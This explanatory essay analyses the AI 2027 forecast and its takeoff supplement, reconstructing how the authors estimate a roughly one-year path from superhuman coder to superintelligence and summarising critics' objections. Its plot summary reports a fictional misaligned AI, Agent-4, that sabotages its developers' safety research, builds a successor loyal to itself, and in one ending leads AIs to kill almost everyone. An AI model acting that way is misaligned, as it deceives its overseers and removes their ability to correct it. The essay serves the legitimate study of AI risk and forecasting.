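# The One-Year Takeoff in AI 2027 and Who Decides During It

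## What are AI 2027 and its takeoff supplement?

AI 2027 is a forecast of the development of artificial intelligence, written as a story. It begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants and runs to about 2030. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that makes forecasts about AI, published it on 3 April 2025 together with several research supplements. The story centres on the takeoff, a period of about a year in which one company's AI systems go from doing all the coding in AI research to surpassing the best humans at every cognitive task. In *Takeoff Forecast*, the supplement on this period, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long it would last and give their reasons.

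### Who wrote it, and how

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of AI 2027, published a forecast in 2021 called *What 2026 Looks Like*, then worked on scenario planning at OpenAI until he broke with the company in 2024. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author, describes AI 2027 in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as the sequel that Kokotajlo had promised but could not write while OpenAI employed him. Alexander, who is not a neutral judge, thinks the 2021 forecast came out remarkably well, though he lists some misses, such as a predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not materialize.

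Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP) that he made a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean worked on computer chips and security, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, AI 2027 also drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which participants spend an afternoon playing out the development of advanced AI.

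Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* because many people talked about superintelligence or an AI takeover, but hardly anyone had described, step by step, how either would come about. They say they started from the present and kept asking what would happen next, then discarded the result and started over many times. The first version they finished ends in disaster. They then wrote a second, more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

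Lifland says that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on large points, such as the timing and the government's role. He thinks any specific guess about what goals an AI will end up with is probably wrong, and he gives the one in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. The authors also trust the story less as it goes on. They think the progress they describe for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Their tabletop exercise opens in April 2027, just after the takeoff has begun, because they regard that as the last point in the scenario that is anywhere near a robust prediction. Nearly the whole takeoff therefore falls in the part of the story they consider least predictable.

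The supplements influenced the story to different degrees. The team forecast computing power early and used the numbers in the text. It made the takeoff forecast late, when changing the length of the takeoff would have required a lot of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the takeoff forecast informed the relative spacing of the milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning. The story as a whole is therefore not the output of a model.

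### The plot

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that speed up AI research. In February 2027 China steals one of them, Agent-2, narrowing OpenBrain's lead. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which can do all the coding, and by September it has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning that training has given it goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to keep using it. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor that serves Agent-4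 instead of the company, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, returns to a weaker model whose reasoning humans can read, and works up from there to a superintelligence that obeys a small group of people.

Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer the choice to slow down but do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Lifland adds that they tried for some time to write a good ending with a longer, safer pause, but could not find one whose geopolitics seemed realistic to them.

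### The terms of the forecast

AI progress comes from hardware, meaning the amount of computing power (compute) a company uses, and from software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn compute into capable AIs. A company makes hardware progress when it buys twice as many chips and trains a larger model on them, and software progress when it finds a method that yields the same model with half the compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent gains to each. The supplement concerns a takeoff driven by software, where feedback is quicker because a company can use a better algorithm almost at once to train its next AI, whereas a better chip design takes a long time to reach mass production. A software intelligence explosion is the rapid acceleration that would follow if AIs kept improving the algorithms that produce AIs.

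Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the takeoff by four milestones, starting with the superhuman coder (SC). To reach this milestone, a company must be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human researchers, using 5% of its compute. Each agent must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times faster than the company's best coder. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers would be able to run 30,000 agents, and each would take about an hour to do a job that takes the best coder 30 hours.

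An SC can build and run experiments, but it need not be good at choosing which ones are worth running. AI 2027 uses the term "research taste" for the ability to choose experiments well and draw the right conclusions from the results. If two teams have the same chips and equally good programmers, but one needs ten experiments to discover that an idea is useless and the other needs only two, the second team has better taste and gets more out of its chips. In the story, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at engineering, but its taste is only that of a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff.

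The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which has research taste as well as coding skill. It can choose which training method to test, a decision that an SC leaves to a scientist. An SAR does the whole job of the best human AI researcher, again 30 times faster and with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers. The SC and SAR may arrive together if coding is the last skill that AIs lack.

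After that comes the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one at the company. The doubling is on a logarithmic scale, so if the best researcher's labor is worth four times the median researcher's, an SIAR's must be worth sixteen times (four times four) the best researcher's. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), the last milestone, must meet the same kind of standard at every cognitive task, measured against a whole profession rather than one company's researchers. In contract law, for example, its lead over the best lawyer would be twice the best lawyer's lead over the median lawyer. In the slowdown ending, the first system at this level, Safer-4, is much better than Einstein at physics and than Bismarck at politics.

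AI 2027 measures how much AIs speed up research with a progress multiplier, which is the rate at which AI software improves with AI help divided by the rate with human researchers alone. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much software progress in one week as it would in five weeks without AI help. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to finish, but it excludes gains from hardware. When Agent-3 makes OpenBrain's software progress four times faster, overall AI progress only about doubles, because half of AI progress comes from growth in compute.

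The multiplier is also relative to the speed of human research. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the example of a training cost that halves every year under human research. A multiplier of 100 would cut the halving time to 3.65 days. But if humans would have run into diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would run into the same limits after roughly 18 to 37 days.

### The headline forecast

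For their dates, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the SC arrives in March 2027, as in the story, and that training compute does not grow afterwards. They then estimate how long human researchers alone would need for each step and shorten the result according to the multiplier.

| Milestone | Median forecast | 80% interval | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | March 2027 (assumed) | none | March 2027 |
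| SAR | July 2027 | March 2027 to March 2028 | August 2027 |
| SIAR | November 2027 | May 2027 to 2034 | November 2027 |
| ASI | April 2028 | June 2027 to beyond 2100 | December 2027 |

The median takeoff thus lasts thirteen months, hence the phrase "about a year". The 80% interval runs from three months to more than seventy years, with a tenth of the probability above its upper end. The forecast therefore gives more than a one in ten chance that ASI would arrive only after 2100, or never. Most of this uncertainty comes from the later steps, since the first is uncertain by only about a year. In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment because there is too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. That month they also pointed readers to a newer model.

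Four professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch made their own estimates for the earlier steps. Their combined median for the SAR was October 2027, three months later than the authors', and their interval extended to April 2029.

In the race ending, ASI arrives in December 2027, nine months after the SC and four months before the forecast's median. The dates differ because AI 2027 fixed the dates in its story while the forecast was still being adjusted, and its authors find the two sets of dates almost equally plausible. The slowdown ending reaches ASI in April 2028, the same month as the median, but this match means little because OpenBrain loses time in that branch by giving up its best model, a decision the forecast doesn't include. Compute also changes in the story. In the slowdown branch, the government has OpenBrain's American competitors sell it most of their compute, which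 raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%.

### When takeoff starts and how long it lasts

The title AI 2027 can lead readers to confuse when takeoff happens with how long it takes. In the scenario, takeoff happens in 2027 and lasts about a year. Lifland told AXRP that the name helped focus readers on the date more than the authors had expected.

The team never agreed on the date. It was Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, but his median had moved to 2028 by publication. According to Astral Codex Ten, the team kept 2027 because he still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members expected a later start and slower automation, and Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Views about the start can also change a lot over time. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI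 timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces Kokotajlo's view back to 2018, when he gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, which suggests a median around 2070.

An argument against the scenario's date for the first SC is not automatically an argument against its estimate of the time from SC to ASI, or vice versa. If the first SC appeared in 2032 and ASI followed in 2033, the scenario would be wrong about the date but right about the duration. The reverse would be true if an SC appeared in March 2027 and a decade of slow work followed.

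The SC's arrival date and the length of the takeoff are not independent, however, because much of the uncertainty in both is about how much capability a given amount of compute and research effort produces. An SC in early 2027 would suggest that it produces a lot, and that the remaining steps may also require little compute and effort, so Kokotajlo and colleagues say that a later SC would lengthen their takeoff forecast. The estimate of about a year therefore assumes an early SC, and it should not be applied unchanged to one that arrives in 2032 or 2035.

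The takeoff supplement covers only how long the takeoff would last; a separate supplement covers when it would start. The takeoff supplement analyzes algorithms, chips and researcher productivity, but not legislatures, courts, company boards or treaties. Knowing that a takeoff would last one year, or ten, is not enough to infer who would make the decisions. AI 2027 answers that question through its story and offers no calculation for it. The story draws on background research, expert interviews and tabletop exercises, and the outcomes of the exercises varied. The AI Futures Project reports that in some of them governments fail to react and cede power to the leading company, and that a few have escalated to a third world war.

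## How does the supplement arrive at about one year?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each step of the takeoff lasts by dividing its human-only time by the progress multiplier. The human-only time is the number of years the company's researchers would need for the step without AI help, and the progress multiplier is how many times faster AI makes their research. If a step would take humans four years and AI makes research five times faster, the step would take four fifths of a year at that speed. But the AI improves during the step, which raises the multiplier, so the step takes less time than that.

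The human-only time comes from a thought experiment. Suppose that a company has just trained its first SC and forbids its staff to use it for research. The number of researchers and the stock of chips stay the same, and no training run may use more compute than the one that produced the SC. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a range of years for how long the staff would need to build an SAR, and then ask the same question about the steps to the SIAR and to ASI.

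Lifland explained to AXRP that the supplement can divide the human-only time by the multiplier because both refer to the same stage of research, where humans and AIs face the same diminishing returns.

### From human-only years to calendar months

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the multiplier at the start and at the end and assume it rises exponentially in between, so each equal share of the work raises it by the same factor. If a step begins at 5 and ends at 25, the multiplier is about 11 halfway through the work, whereas a linear rise would put it at 15. A simulation draws a human-only time at random from the estimated range, calculates the calendar time, and repeats this many times.

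A short formula reproduces most of the result. Let H be the human-only time, a the multiplier at the start of the step and b the multiplier at the end. After a fraction p of the work, the multiplier is a(b/a)^p, so the next small piece of work, dp, takes H dp divided by that number. Adding up the pieces from p = 0 to p = 1 gives:

time = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. H/a is the time the step would take if the multiplier never rose, and the rest of the expression is the factor by which the rising multiplier shortens that time. For the step from SC to SAR, H is 4 years, a is 5 and b is 25. H/a is 0.8 years, 1 − a/b is 0.8 and ln(b/a) is 1.61, so the step takes 0.40 years, or just under five months. The first half of the work takes 3.3 months and the second half takes 1.5.

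| Step | Human-only time (median) | Multiplier, start to end | Time from the formula | Simulated median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The formula column is a reconstruction from median inputs, whereas the simulation uses whole ranges. The two columns differ visibly only in the first row, where the simulation includes a 15% chance that the SC is already an SAR and the step therefore takes no time. Including those runs lowers the median human-only time for the step from 4 years to about 3.3, and the formula then gives 0.33 years.

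With these medians, the company does about 118 years' worth of human research during the takeoff, 95 of them in the last two months. The estimate of about a year therefore depends heavily on very high multipliers near the end.

The three simulated medians add up to about nine months, but the median for the whole takeoff is thirteen, because each step has a small chance of taking extremely long and none can take less than zero time. Suppose a project has two independent steps, each with a 60% chance of taking three months and a 40% chance of taking three years. The median for each step is three months, but the chance that both are short is only 36%, so the median for the project is more than three years, not six months. The simulated steps are not independent, since a run with a slow early step tends to have slow later ones, and this weakens the effect without removing it. The effect is clearest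 at the end, where the median date for ASI is five months after the median date for the SIAR, although the last step on its own has a median of two months.

### Four years from coder to researcher

To estimate the first human-only time, Kokotajlo and Lifland list reasons why an excellent coder might still be a poor scientist, and give each a probability. They put a 15% chance on there being no gap, because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines, and a great engineer may differ from a great scientist mainly in what they know. The first SC could then be an SAR, or very nearly one.

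In another 55% of cases, the SC lacks scientific skill because its training environments didn't develop it. A training environment is a set of tasks and a way to score the results. The researchers would have to build new ones in which an AI must, for example, manage a team of SCs, replicate a paper, or predict an experiment's result before running it. If these environments need no more compute than the old ones (25%), Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that the work would take humans two years, with an 80% interval of one to four. If they need a lot more compute (30%), the researchers must first find algorithms efficient enough to do the training on the chips they have. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess about five years for this case, with an interval of two to fifteen.

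The remaining 30% covers the case where an obstacle requires new science. Perhaps researchers have to learn from far less data than coders do, and current training methods can't produce that ability. Or perhaps research is much harder to score than code, which either passes its tests or doesn't. Kokotajlo and Lifland again guess that overcoming the obstacle would take about five years. They expect it to take years but not decades because AI research overcame many similar obstacles in the past decade. They also reason that most obstacles big enough to prevent an SAR in 2027 would have prevented an SC that year too, and the forecast assumes that the SC has arrived.

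Setting aside the 15%, the supplement approximates the mixture with a single curve that has a median of four years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. Mixing the cases directly gives nearly the same median but an upper end of about 12 years, and elsewhere the supplement gives an upper end of 20. These discrepancies hardly affect the median, but they show how rough the estimate is. It uses no data apart from the comparison with the past decade.

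### A multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that an SC would make coding about 100 times faster, because it combines 30-fold speed with a much larger workforce and the skill of the best coder. Research as a whole would speed up far less, because experiments would still take time to run and people would still have to discuss the results and decide what to try next. To estimate how much more a company could learn from the same chips if coding took almost no time, they multiply several guesses.

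| Effect of very fast coding | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Running smaller experiments where possible | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Designing richer experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

The largest factor comes from giving the best team all of a company's chips. A company normally divides its chips among several teams, because a single team would leave them idle while it wrote its next piece of code. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest that raising the best team's share from 20% to 100% might make it only about 1.5 times faster today. With an SC, the next experiment would be ready almost as soon as the last one finished, so the same change could make the team about five times faster.

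The factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval of 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland settle on 5, which they call "just a guess". They say the number might be higher because an SC would also help a little with choosing experiments, or lower because multiplying factors in the same way gives an implausibly high number for the SAR.

### A multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the SAR's multiplier by three methods and get 417, 26 and 24.

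The 417 comes from extending the list of factors above. The supplement adds, among other things, a factor of 2 to 8 for better research taste from putting more thought into each decision, and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for the higher quality of that thought. It then multiplies everything by the SC's 5, but discards the result as feeling too high.

There is also some evidence that the method inflates its results. In March 2024, the research group Forethought interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies, and it published the results in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewees estimated the overall speedup from automating a company, as well as the contributions of separate causes, such as eliminating bugs or designing better experiments. The overall estimates averaged about 5, but when Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the separate contributions,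 they got an average of about 14. They conclude that multiplying separate guesses tends to overshoot. But the SC's multiplier of 5 comes from the same procedure, with no survey to check it against. If the procedure overshot by a similar factor, the SC's multiplier would be closer to 2.

The estimate of 26 starts from an imaginary company whose employees all work 30 times faster. Each of them then has only a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking, so the first step is to estimate how much research slows down when compute is scarce. Kokotajlo and Lifland relied on two informal polls. In a Twitter poll, 185 people estimated how much faster their research would go with ten times as much compute. The median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times, toward the upper end. AI safety researchers answered the same question in a Slack poll, with a median of 1.18 times. They also estimated how fast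 research would go with a tenth of the compute, and the median answer was 0.6 times its current speed.

The calculation uses only the reverse question. It drew six answers, two of them from one person who distinguished theoretical from empirical work, and they ranged from 0.2 to 1. Kokotajlo and Lifland then lowered the median from 0.6 to 0.4, because research at frontier companies probably depends more on compute than the respondents' research does. Extrapolating from a tenth of the compute to a thirtieth, they find that research would run at 22% of full speed. Thirty times 22% is about 7, which is the multiplier for a company of humans who are 30 times faster. Their formula, 0.4 raised to the power log 30/log 10, gives 26% rather than 22%, so the multiplier should be nearly 8. The adjustment from 0.6 to 0.4 has a much larger effect than this error, because the unadjusted median would have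 given 14. Lifland would also raise the 7 to about 10 because AIs don't sleep, but Kokotajlo would not.

Three more adjustments turn this company into one with SARs. Having 30 times as many workers contributes a factor of 3, estimated by brainstorming what the extra workers could usefully do. Making everyone as good as the best researcher contributes a factor of 2.5. The last factor lowers the total because a workforce of near-identical copies would lack the variety of a human one. The supplement puts it between 0.28 and 0.95 and calls this a wild guess. The result is 26, with a 90% interval of 8 to 139.

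The factor of 2.5 comes from a survey the authors conducted between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher or engineer, rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, higher than the factor of 4 the authors had expected. A real company already has some excellent people, so they assume that raising everyone to the top would capture half of this gain on a logarithmic scale, which gives the square root of 6.25, or 2.5.

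The estimate of 24 uses the Forethought interviews directly. The interviewers described a company in which 30 AI copies of each employee work 30 times as fast, while compute keeps growing at its recent rate. They asked researchers how the overall pace of AI progress at frontier companies would then compare with today's. One researcher thought that 60 years of progress would take three, a factor of 20. Another thought that three years of progress would take two, a factor of 1.5, but that 30 years would take ten. A third thought that three years of progress would take under four months, but that ten years would take three or four years. Most of the researchers named the time that experiments take to run as the main constraint.

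Kokotajlo and Lifland take the average answer of about 5 and double it, because the question concerned overall progress and about half of that comes from compute. They multiply again by 2.5, because the interviewers had described copies of every employee, not just the best one. This gives 24, with a 90% interval of 5 to 112. They were surprised that 24 and 26 were so close, and chose 25.

The agreement between the estimates of 24 and 26 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both use the factor of 2.5 from the survey of eight friends. Also, only the 26 includes the penalty for a workforce without variety, which roughly halves the estimate. The interviewees had imagined copies of a whole staff, with all its variety, so the same penalty should apply to their answers and would bring the 24 down to about 12. Using 12.5 instead of 25 would also halve the later multipliers, which build on this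 one, and the three steps in the formula would then add up to 1.4 years instead of 0.85.

Forethought also warns that the interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks, and that the researchers' views are most representative of people who expect fairly rapid AI progress. The report thanks Lifland, among others, for feedback.

The multipliers in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story differ slightly from the supplement's. They rise from 4 in March 2027 to 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September. On the supplement's scale, a multiplier of 50 is about 30% of the way from an SAR to an SIAR.

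### Beyond the best human researcher

For the SIAR, the supplement returns to the eight friends, who had also estimated how much of the gap between median and best employees came from taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, rather than from engineering. The median estimate for taste alone was a factor of 3.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland use this lower number because they expect further gains to come mainly from taste once AIs do all the engineering. Taste also isn't limited by compute the way coding is, because better taste gets more out of the same chips.

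An SIAR is by definition above the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median. Each gap is a factor of 3.25, so two gaps make a factor of 10.6, which the supplement rounds to 10. Multiplying the SAR's 25 by 10 gives 250. The supplement estimates that ASI is a further 1.25 jumps above SIAR, each the size of the jump from SAR to SIAR. That would multiply the 250 by almost 18, but the supplement reduces the factor to 8 because of diminishing returns, which gives 2,000.

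Nobody has observed a researcher at either level. The calculation takes a difference between humans and assumes that it repeats above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland defend this by arguing that research taste shows no sign of levelling off among the best humans, so the best human is unlikely to be near the limit. They think AIs at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the top humans, but admit that estimating the limit is like wading into the ocean and guessing how deep it is miles from shore.

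Researchers can now test part of this directly. In Anthropic's TASTE test, a model sees two research proposals and predicts which one human researchers rated higher. Where a second researcher had scored both proposals in a pair, the two researchers preferred the same one 83% of the time. Researchers can use a test like this to track a model's taste as it improves through the human range, but not to measure how much faster research would go if taste were ten times better than anyone's, which the multiplier of 250 depends on.

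### Where the 19 and 95 years come from

The human-only times for the later steps come from a formula for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AIs improve by the same factor each time the total amount of research done doubles. Each such improvement therefore takes twice as much research as the one before.

The supplement starts with an AI that matches the company's median researcher, and estimates that humans would have done about 10 years' worth of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time it exists. Getting from there to an SAR would take humans another 5 years. This is essentially the four years from SC to SAR plus a little more, since an AI equal to the median researcher would arrive slightly before the SC. This raises the total by half, from 10 years to 15.

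The gap from SAR to SIAR is twice as large, so the total must grow by 50% two more times, from 15 years to 22.5 and then to 33.75. Subtracting the 15 years already done leaves 18.75, which is rounded to 19.

The result depends strongly on the estimate of 5 years for the step from the median researcher to the SAR. If that step took 10 years, the total would double from 10 to 20, and the next step would need two more doublings, from 20 to 80, which would take 60 years instead of 19. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the 5-year estimate an 80% interval of 1 to 25 years. At the ends of that interval, the formula gives about 2.3 and 390 years for the next step, close to the 2.3 and 380 they report.

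The same numbers imply a value for the returns to research, which economists and forecasters call r. It is the number of times AI research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles once. Growth from 10 years of research to 15 is 0.58 of a doubling. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume this improves the AI's research by a factor of about 5, or 2.3 doublings, in line with their survey. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. With the taste-only factor of 3.25, which they use for the SIAR's multiplier, r would be about 2.9.

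Progress accelerates on a fixed stock of chips only if r is greater than 1. If r equals 1, doubling the total research makes the AIs twice as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as much work, so it takes just as long. When r is higher, the AIs' speed grows faster than the work required, so each doubling takes less time than the last. At an r of 4 the acceleration is strong, but other forecasters have argued for much lower values.

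But the supplement contains no evidence for 4 beyond the guesses that went into it. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post introducing its later model, that the value was "crudely estimated" by working backward from the human-only time for the first step. The post adds that, with median inputs, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. So the guess of four years sets both the length of the first step and, through r, how quickly returns diminish in later steps.

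Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the step from SIAR to ASI by counting how many jumps of the SAR-to-SIAR size it contains. Reaching the required standard in AI research across the whole field, not just within one company, takes a bit less than one jump, and extending the ability to every other cognitive task takes about half a jump. They raise the total from 1.25 to 1.5 because they expect r to fall over time. With median inputs, the diminishing-returns formula gives about 80 years. The simulation gives a median of 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the million is probably too high, but they find it conceivable that progress without any new chips would slow down that much.

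The half jump is a bold assumption because it means an AI that excels at AI research needs comparatively little extra work to become superhuman at law, persuasion and everything else. A reader made this point in the discussion of the essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Amdahl's law says that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole). One of the supplement's authors agreed that they hadn't justified the step thoroughly and said they hadn't got around to it. The author gave two reasons for the step. Skill at long and varied projects should carry over from one field to another, and an AI that learns from very little data could quickly pick up the knowledge a new field requires.

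### Guesses, surveys and omissions

The seven main inputs are estimates, not measurements. The three human-only times and the SC's multiplier are the authors' guesses, and the other multipliers combine guesses with a few researchers' opinions about imaginary companies. Lifland told AXRP that the human-only times were the rougher part, and that the method's biggest weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Kokotajlo supplied ideas for some of these times, and Lifland extrapolated from them to further milestones. Because the two divided the inputs between them instead of each estimating all seven, the forecast represents Kokotajlo's view more than Lifland's.

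The surveys are better evidence, but they measure what people believe about a speedup none of them has experienced. Lifland wrote in the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* that a later, larger and still unpublished survey gave similar results. A larger survey reduces the risk that the eight friends are unusual, but it doesn't help if researchers in general misjudge how much a company of brilliant colleagues would achieve.

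The speedup from existing AI is not much help in checking the multipliers, because even a good measurement of a speedup of 2 would be little evidence about whether an SAR would bring 25 or 12. In the same comments, Lifland cited a late-2024 survey in which four frontier researchers put the speedup from existing AI at 1.15. *Simpler AI timelines model* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, assumes a speedup of 1.33 to 2 in January 2026 for its forecast. That range fits the story, in which AI makes software progress 1.5 times faster in early 2026, but it is an assumption and not an experimental result. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who worked at METR when they recorded the interview, said that METR can't really measure the speedup anymore because nobody wants to give up using AI.

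Three of the outside forecasters from FutureSearch estimated the step from SAR to SIAR, assuming that the SAR arrives in 2027. Their combined median for the human-only time was 11.5 years, compared with 19 in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, but they expected the step to take a full year instead of 0.3 years. Dividing the human-only time by the calendar time suggests an average multiplier of about 12 for the FutureSearch forecasters and about 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland.

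The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reached a similar view in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. To Greenblatt, the multipliers seemed too high and the human-only times somewhat too long, errors that would partly cancel out. On balance, Greenblatt expected a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland say they lacked the time to model two important things, one of which is their own uncertainty about the multipliers. The simulation varies the human-only times but keeps the multipliers fixed at 5, 25, 250 and 2,000, so the very wide interval around their forecast is still too narrow in this respect. The interview-based method alone gave a range of 5 to 112 for the SAR's multiplier. If the later multipliers change in proportion to it and the human-only times stay at their medians, the three steps in the formula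 add up to about three years at the low end of that range and about four months at the high end.

The supplement also leaves out growth in compute, for both training and experiments. This omission makes the forecast slower, especially in runs where software progress stalls. In a run that reaches ASI only after 2100, the company's compute stays at its 2027 level for more than seventy years.

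## What could make the takeoff last years instead?

The takeoff would last longer if AIs sped up research less, or if the steps required more research, than Kokotajlo and Lifland expect. Critics have argued for both. The table uses the formula from the previous section and changes one assumption at a time to show how much such errors would matter.

| Assumption | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Whole takeoff |
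|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median inputs | 0.40 years | 0.30 years | 0.16 years | 0.9 years |
| Multiplier stays at 250 after the SIAR | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Every multiplier halved | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| First step, and the gap from median researcher to SAR, need twice the research | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 2.7 |
| Multiplier stays at 25 after the SAR | 0.40 | 0.76 | 3.80 | 5.0 |
| Multiplier never rises above 5 | 0.80 | 3.80 | 19.00 | 23.6 |

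Halving every multiplier only doubles the length of the takeoff, from about 0.85 years to 1.7, but capping the multiplier at 25 stretches it to five years. An SAR already matches the best human researcher, so a multiplier above 25 has to come mainly from research taste better than any human's. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that without better choice of experiments, limited hardware and waiting times would cause sharply diminishing returns to research. The one-year estimate therefore depends on research taste far above the human range.

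The FutureSearch forecasters' longer medians, 0.55 years from SC to SAR and one year from SAR to SIAR, also suggest a takeoff of more than a year. But they thought a very long delay was less likely than Kokotajlo and Lifland did. Their interval for the second step ended at 2.1 years, while Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval ended at 56 years. The supplement gives no FutureSearch estimate for the last step, which contains most of the human-only research.

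### Experiments need chips

A researcher who thinks 30 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect that 5% of OpenBrain's chips could run the equivalent of 50,000 agents, each 30 times faster than the best human. These agents would make thinking abundant without adding to the supply of chips needed for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

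Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett made a version of the argument for the research group Epoch AI. They think r, the returns to research, is probably near or below 1 once you account for the need for experiments and data. If r starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 before software becomes ten times more efficient. They also argue that automating AI research takes such a wide range of abilities that AI might automate ordinary work first.

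Epoch's GATE, a model of AI and the economy, reflects a similar view. In GATE, software progress depends on how much of the world's output people invest in it, so more efficient software doesn't directly speed up research. By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level. The comparable cap in an earlier model by Tom Davidson, a researcher now at Forethought, is a trillion times. Epoch does not claim that GATE predicts well once AI has automated nearly all work.

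Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the limit of 10,000 far too low. They expect AI research to be automated early because companies have strong incentives to automate it and plenty of data on it, and because it requires mostly cognitive skills. They agree that experiments are a bottleneck, but argue that an AI with better research taste learns more from each one. They cite their survey of researchers and the very high salaries of top researchers as evidence that talent matters even when chips are scarce. Both pieces of evidence concern differences between humans, so they support the multiplier of 25 better than the multiplier of 250.

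*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to measure whether research labor can replace compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying much more compute per employee. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change.

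The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to labor when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plentiful AI labor can make up for scarce chips. Below 1, they are complements, and the supply of compute limits research effort no matter how much labor is added.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated that the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, which would make a software intelligence explosion possible. Because larger models may need larger experiments, they then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimate fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labor can't replace experiments at all.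 The estimates differ because compute became cheaper each year, but the largest models grew so quickly that the cost of an experiment at their scale rose faster than wages.

The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent one third as much on it as on training in every year. They took that ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in the ratio would affect the estimates only if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption also fixes in advance the number of large experiments, which is the quantity the second version is about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Definitions may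 differ, but that is nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training, while Whitfill and Wu assumed one third as much.

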